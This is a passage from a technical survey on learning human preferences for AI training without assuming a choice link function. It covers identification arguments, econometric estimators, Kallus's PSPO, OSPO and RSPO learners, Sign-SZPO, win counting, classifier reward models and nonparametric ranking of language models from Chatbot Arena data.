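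Comparisons largely avoid this problem because the annotator sees exactly two responses. The problem can return if the annotator reads only the opening of each, because the model then attributes the choice to text the annotator never saw.

### What later work has changed

Hong and colleagues concluded that better models of human behaviour should lead to better rewards. They also noted that reward learning doesn't settle whose reward to learn or how to combine different people's values. This matters in a later example from Gölz and colleagues, where every comparison is even. The model of each individual user is exactly right, yet the data can't identify the best response. The linear bound doesn't apply here because it assumes that the data identify one true reward.

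Collecting data differently might supply the missing information that a better link can't. Raheja and Pochhi, citing earlier work, report that identifying different types of annotator requires rankings of at least three responses. Gölz and colleagues note that if each user makes two or more comparisons, a method could in principle use the correlations between that user's answers. Developers can try this only if they record which annotator gave each answer.

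## Can preferences be learned without assuming a link?

Preferences can be learned without assuming a link, but each method has a drawback. If people compare three or more options in enough combinations, their choices determine the spacing of the scores as well as their order, even when F is unknown. Simpler methods recover only the order, or only the direction in which a policy should change. Some methods need far more comparisons than a model with a known link, and one needs new comparisons at every step of training. Unlike these methods, a Bayesian prior over several links restricts F to the links the analyst lists.

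### What choices reveal when F is unknown

If the same strictly increasing F applies to every pair, equal choice probabilities mean equal score gaps, so we can compare gaps without assuming a formula for F. Suppose people choose A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% and A over C 80.8%. A's lead over B then equals B's lead over C. If we call that lead one unit, A leads C by two units, so F must be 70% at one unit and 80.8% at two. If people choose D over E 80.8% of the time, D also leads E by two units.

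The direct comparison of A with C is essential. The earlier chain, where D beat C 85% of the time, lacked this comparison, and the logistic and normal links ranked A and D in opposite orders. With it, A would rank above D if it beat C more than 85% of the time, and below D if it beat C less often.

Nathan Kallus gives a general proof in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*. Suppose two different sets of scores both explain the choices, each with its own link. The gaps in one set must then be an increasing function m of the gaps in the other. Gaps add up along a chain of three responses, so

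m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v).

This is Cauchy's functional equation, and its only increasing solutions are straight lines through zero. So the two sets of scores can differ only in their unit and in each prompt's zero point, which are arbitrary even when the link is known. If each prompt has only two possible responses, there is no chain, and the data require only that m(−t) = −m(t). An analyst could then stretch all the large gaps and adjust the link to match, without changing any predicted choice.

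The proof requires gaps of almost every size. For any gap u in the range of the data and any small gap v, there must be a prompt with three responses separated by u and v, and people could be asked to compare any two of the three. A handful of options can't meet this condition. In the example above, the data show only that a pair people split 76–24 has a gap between one and two units.

We can learn much less if F may differ from pair to pair and we assume only that the better option wins more than half the time. The choices then reveal only the sign of each reward gap. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 imply the same signs as rewards of 0, 1 and 10, but the two sets lead to different policies. In the earlier example with a uniform reference, the best policy for the first set gave the three responses probabilities of 9%, 24% and 67%. At the same divergence from the reference, the best policy for the second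 set gives them 14%, 17% and 69%.

We can learn more from the signs of score gaps if the score is a weighted sum of features. If people are evenly split when one answer is 1 unit better on accuracy and 2 units worse on tone, accuracy must have twice the weight of tone. Enough break-even points like this determine all the weights, apart from their overall scale. Kallus doubts that signs can also determine much more complex scores, because a flexible function can change its shape without changing the sign of any gap.

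### Methods from econometrics

Economists have worked on this problem since the 1970s, mostly for scores that are weighted sums. In 1975 Charles Manski proposed the maximum score estimator, which picks the weights that predict the most choices correctly. It uses only the signs of the score gaps, so F can vary from pair to pair. Kim and Pollard later showed that its error shrinks as n^(−1/3), where n is the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes eight times as much data instead of the usual four. In 1992 Joel Horowitz replaced the count of correct predictions with a smooth approximation, which brings the rate closer to the usual n^(−1/2) if the link is smooth enough.

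Other estimators gain precision by assuming that one unknown link applies to every pair. Stephen Cosslett's 1983 method estimates the weights and the link together by maximum likelihood. Aaron Han's 1987 maximum rank correlation estimator chooses the weights so that, as far as possible, the first option wins more often in pairs with larger score gaps. Robert Sherman proved in 1993 that the error of Han's estimator shrinks as n^(−1/2). In the same year, Klein and Spady published a method that reaches the smallest large-sample variance possible when the link is unknown, which Han's generally does not.

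### Turning an unknown link into a policy problem

Kallus adapts three of these ideas to train a policy directly. The aim is the policy with the highest average reward among those within a fixed divergence of the reference policy. With the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the derivation of DPO carries over to any link, so for some β

P(y chosen over y′) = F(βt) = Ψ(t), where t = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − log(π(y′)/π_ref(y′)).

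DPO uses the same t with a logistic Ψ, but here Ψ can be any increasing curve, so the unknown β becomes part of it. Economists call this a single-index model because a pair affects the choice only through one number, the index t. Each candidate policy assigns an index to every comparison, and training searches for the policy whose index, passed through some increasing curve, best fits the choices.

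The result has no natural scale, so a final step sets the scale. The developer raises the ratio π/π_ref to a power, rescales the probabilities to add up to one, and adjusts the power until the divergence matches the chosen budget. This search over a single number needs prompts but no further human judgments. With m prompts, it adds an error of roughly 1/√m.

### Three ways to fit the index

The first learner, PSPO, follows Cosslett. For each candidate policy, it sorts the comparisons by their index and uses isotonic regression to fit the non-decreasing curve that makes the outcomes most probable. Suppose five comparisons, in order of their index, end in loss, win, loss, win, win for the first response. The best curve assigns win probabilities of 0, ½, ½, 1 and 1, so the likelihood is ¼. A policy that sorts the same comparisons as loss, loss, win, win, win has a likelihood of 1, so it fits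 better. Kallus proves that PSPO converges to the best policy but gives no rate. The fitted curve also changes abruptly when two comparisons swap places, which makes training difficult.

OSPO, the second learner, follows Klein and Spady. It estimates the choice probability at each value of the index by averaging the outcomes of other comparisons with similar values (kernel regression), then adjusts the policy to raise the likelihood under the estimated curve. If the true curve is smooth enough, errors in estimating it have a negligible effect on the policy. For simple classes of policies, the error then shrinks at about n^(−1/2), the usual rate with a known link. However, the estimated curve doesn't have to increase, so an index with every sign reversed fits just as well and would produce a policy that favors low rewards. Checking that the index correlates positively with the choices rules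 out this reversal.

RSPO, the third learner, follows Han and ranks pairs of pairs. It takes one comparison that the first response won and one that it lost, and checks whether the index is higher for the win. This uses information that the signs alone don't contain. Suppose people choose the better response 90% of the time in one pair and 75% in another. An index that gives the second pair the larger gap ranks fewer of these pairs of pairs correctly, even though it has the right sign for both.

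RSPO has no curve to estimate, but its guarantee can be much weaker. For one fairly rich class of policies, the bound on the error shrinks as n^(−1/4) for OSPO and n^(−1/12) for RSPO. Halving the bound would take 16 times as much data for OSPO and about 4,000 times as much for RSPO. Both bounds are upper limits on the error, so the real difference may be smaller.

The practical version of RSPO also makes more assumptions than the theory. A count of correctly ordered pairs has no useful gradient for training a network, so Kallus replaces it with the loss log(1 + e^(−(sᵢ + sⱼ))), where sᵢ is the index of comparison i with the chosen response first. If people compare only one pair of responses, this loss is lowest when the index equals the log-odds of the choice, as in DPO. The loss therefore reintroduces the logistic link, and the convergence theorem no longer applies directly.

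All three guarantees assume that the policy class contains the best policy, that the data cover the responses the reference policy can produce, and that the same link function holds for every pair. They therefore do not apply when the noise depends on the pair, as when an answer is compared with an edited version of itself.

### How the three learners performed

The simulation described earlier trained a small neural network on 1,000 comparisons to choose among ten actions, with the true link shifted away from the logistic by varying amounts. Kallus ran it 1,000 times for each size of shift, and OSPO earned the highest average reward at every size. OSPO beat DPO even at zero shift, where the logistic link is correct, so that lead must have a cause other than a wrong link. PSPO earned less than OSPO, but its reward changed little as the shift grew. RSPO held up better than DPO under small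 shifts but deteriorated under large ones, which Kallus attributes to RSPO's logistic loss.

The order was different in the small Qwen3 test, where the reference model wrote two responses to each of 5,000 prompts. RSPO was the most stable of the three learners. PSPO and OSPO gave noisier results and needed 5% of the logistic curve mixed in to keep training from stalling, so both still relied partly on an assumed link.

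Kallus advises reading this experiment qualitatively. By default, each run made 25 updates, using about 400 of the 5,000 comparisons. The evaluation used only 64 prompts, all from the same set as the training data. The experiment shows that the methods can run on a language model, but it is too small to establish which one a developer should use.

### Training on majority votes

Zhang and Ying avoid estimating the link altogether. Their algorithm, described in *Sign-SZPO*, asks only which of two policies is better. Each round has four steps:

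1. Shift all the policy's weights a short distance in a random direction v.
2. Let the original and the shifted policy each produce N batches of D attempts at the task.
3. Ask an evaluator which batch is better in each of the N pairs.
4. Take a step along v if the shifted policy wins the majority, and along −v otherwise.

If the votes are right and the shift is small, each step has a positive component along the gradient, the direction of fastest improvement. A single step may still be almost perpendicular to the gradient, but the sideways components cancel on average. The steps don't require the size of the improvement, so the link function F doesn't need to be known. It only has to be increasing, symmetric and smooth, with a positive slope at zero.

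A majority vote can still favour the wrong policy. In an earlier example, a policy that earned 1 in 70% of attempts and 0 otherwise usually beat a better one that always earned 0.85. If the evaluator instead compares averages over batches of ten attempts, the worse policy's batch wins only 15% of the time. Larger batches therefore help, although people may struggle to judge ten attempts as a whole.

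Zhang and Ying prove that, apart from logarithmic factors and constants, the expected size of the gradient after T rounds is at most

√d × (√(H/T) + 1/(√F′(0) N^(1/4)) + √ε_D),

where d is the number of weights in the policy and H is the length of an attempt. The term ε_D is the smallest difference in average reward that comparisons of batches of size D can reliably detect, and it shrinks at least as fast as H/√D. Halving the middle term takes 16 times as many comparisons per round. The link's slope at zero still affects the speed, and reaching this rate requires a shift distance in step 1 that depends on the unknown link. A small gradient also doesn't guarantee the best policy, because the algorithm may have stopped at a local optimum.

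Zhang and Ying tested the algorithm on two simulated robots, with one attempt per batch and one comparison per round. The table gives the average final return over 50 runs for a simulated evaluator whose true link was either logistic or linear. ZPG makes the same random shifts but assumes a logistic link to estimate how much better one policy is than another. The evolution strategy keeps whichever policy the evaluator prefers.

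| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Reward model, then policy training | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |
| Evolution strategy | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |

Under the linear link, ZPG's return fell by 22% and 8% on the two robots, while Sign-SZPO's fell by 3% and 2%. This comparison is the most informative because the two algorithms differ mainly in whether they use the link. The evolution strategy also assumes no link, yet its return rose by a third on one robot and fell by 22% on the other, so the different noise in the answers also affects returns.

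The method's main drawback is that every round requires new judgments of the current policy, so developers can't use it with an existing data set. It also explores one random direction at a time. The robots' policies were small networks with two layers of 64 units. For a model with a billion weights, the factor √d in the bound is about 32,000.

### Counting wins

If only the order of a fixed set of options matters, the analyst can rank them by how many comparisons each one won. Shah and Wainwright study this method for pairs chosen at random. They take an option's average win rate as its true score, which gives the correct order under strong stochastic transitivity.

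Suppose there are n options and people compare each pair m times on average. Counting then identifies the top k with probability at least 1 − 1/n^14, provided that the scores of the options ranked k and k + 1 differ by at least 8√(log n/(nm)). If the difference can be as small as one seventh of √(log n/(nm)), every method has at least a one-in-seven chance of failure in the worst case, even when the data are known to follow Bradley-Terry. Knowing the link therefore reduces the required difference by at most a constant factor.

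However, that constant could be large. With 100 options and a difference of 5 percentage points, the guarantee requires about 1,200 comparisons per pair, while the lower bound rules out success only below about 0.4 comparisons per pair.

In simulations with 500 options, Shah and Wainwright compared counting with Spectral MLE, an algorithm designed for Bradley-Terry data. Both methods found the top 125 options without error when the data followed Bradley-Terry or Thurstone. When no link fitted the choices, or when two groups had opposite preferences, Spectral MLE often failed while counting succeeded. Counting was also about 100,000 times faster.

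These failures aren't evidence against maximum likelihood in general. The simulation compared every pair equally often, so a full Bradley-Terry fit would have given the same ranking as counting.

Counting was also more accurate on three small sets of judgments with known right answers, collected through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for paid tasks. In one, workers judged which pair of cities was further apart.

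Counting wins does not correct for the strength of the opponents. If A wins 80% of its comparisons against weak options and B wins 50% against strong ones, counting puts A first, although B may be better. A model with a link could adjust for this. Counting also doesn't measure how far apart the rewards are, and it can't rank chatbot answers that each appear in a single comparison.

### Classifiers in place of Bradley-Terry

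A classifier can extend win counting to responses that nobody has compared. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, start from a property they call order consistency, which means that a reward model's scores put responses in the right order. A model used only to pick the best of several responses needs this property, but the spacing between its scores doesn't have to be right.

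One method splits each comparison into two examples, labelling the chosen response as a win and the rejected one as a loss. Any standard classifier can learn to predict wins from a response's features, and its predicted log-odds of a win serve as the reward. The reward therefore reflects how often similar responses beat the opponents they faced. It ranks responses correctly under any increasing link if all the opponents come from one distribution, but it can rank them incorrectly if some responses face stronger opponents than others.

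The classifier distorts the spacing between rewards even when data is unlimited and the true link is logistic. Suppose three responses have rewards of 0, 1 and 5, and their opponents are drawn evenly from the same three. The classifier's scores are then −1.05, −0.34 and 1.55. The upper gap is 2.6 times the lower one instead of 4 times. This error would distort a policy trained with a Kullback-Leibler penalty.

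Sun and colleagues compared classifiers with Bradley-Terry reward models in more than 12,000 runs. They varied the base model, the data set, how responses were sampled, the number of comparisons and the share of wrong labels. A separate reward model stood in for human annotators. It also scored the response that each trained model ranked highest out of 500. The classifiers generally did better, especially when labels were noisy, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

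These results don't test robustness to a wrong link. In the main experiments, the simulated annotators picked the better response with probability σ(b × gap), where b measures their skill. This is the Bradley-Terry model, so its link was correct even in the noisy runs where the classifiers did better. Their advantage must come from something else, perhaps being easier to train on noisy labels.

The theoretical guarantee for order consistency is also hard to apply. It requires the model to match more than 85% of the annotators' choices, but the reward models in the earlier table matched 69% to 79% of held-out human choices.

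Sun and colleagues also found that reward models improved when annotators compared responses to different prompts, with the largest improvement when responses to the same prompt were similar in quality. Responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, so fewer labels are wrong. However, the simulated annotator scored all responses on one scale, and people may find it much harder to say whether a good poem is better than a correct proof.

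### Ranking language models without a link

Public leaderboards rank language models by asking people to choose between two models' answers to the same prompt, and many of them use Bradley-Terry. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, define each model's score directly from the choice probabilities instead. They consider three definitions:

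- **Borda score:** the model's average chance of beating another model.
- **Bradley-Terry projection:** the scores whose differences come closest, in least squares, to the log-odds of the choices. The logistic link here defines a unit and doesn't have to describe how people choose.
- **Rank centrality:** the share of time that an imaginary user would spend on each model when repeatedly switching to a different one, with a higher chance of switching to models that people prefer to the current one.

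The three definitions can produce different rankings from the same data. In the earlier example, where a 51% majority preferred A to each rival but B had the highest average win rate, rank centrality ranks A first, while the other two definitions rank B first. An analyst who drops the link must therefore choose a definition of "best" instead.

To estimate the scores, Frauen and colleagues train a classifier to predict people's choices for each prompt and pair of models, then correct its predictions with the actual choices. For a single pair, the corrected estimate is the average over all prompts of

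q + (S/π)(Y − q),

where q is the predicted chance that the first model wins, S is 1 if people judged the pair on that prompt and 0 otherwise, π is the probability that they would judge it, and Y is 1 if the first model won. Suppose the classifier predicts 60% for each of 1,000 prompts, but people judge a random 200 of them and prefer the first model in 140. The correction raises the estimate to 70%. An accurate classifier reduces the uncertainty, and a poor one does little harm.

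In simulations with known true scores, 95% confidence intervals based on the classifier alone contained the true value in only 5% to 20% of runs. With the correction, they contained it in 85% to 97%. A further simulation compared the projection with a corrected estimator that assumes the Bradley-Terry model. The projection was less accurate when Bradley-Terry was true and more accurate when it was false.

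Frauen and colleagues then ranked 20 language models using public Chatbot Arena data with 32,980 prompts. All three definitions gave rankings close to the published one, and the Bradley-Terry projection differed from it most. Since nobody knows the true ranking, the comparison doesn't show which definition is better.

The method needs some comparisons of every pair of models, because without a link it can't infer missing pairs from chains of others. The 20 models form 190 pairs, so the data contain about 170 comparisons per pair on average. If people rarely compare two models, π is small and a few labels get very large weights. The method also assumes that, given the prompt, whether a comparison gets a label doesn't depend on what the label would be. If users vote mainly when one response is strikingly good, the scores will be biased in a way the correction can't remove.
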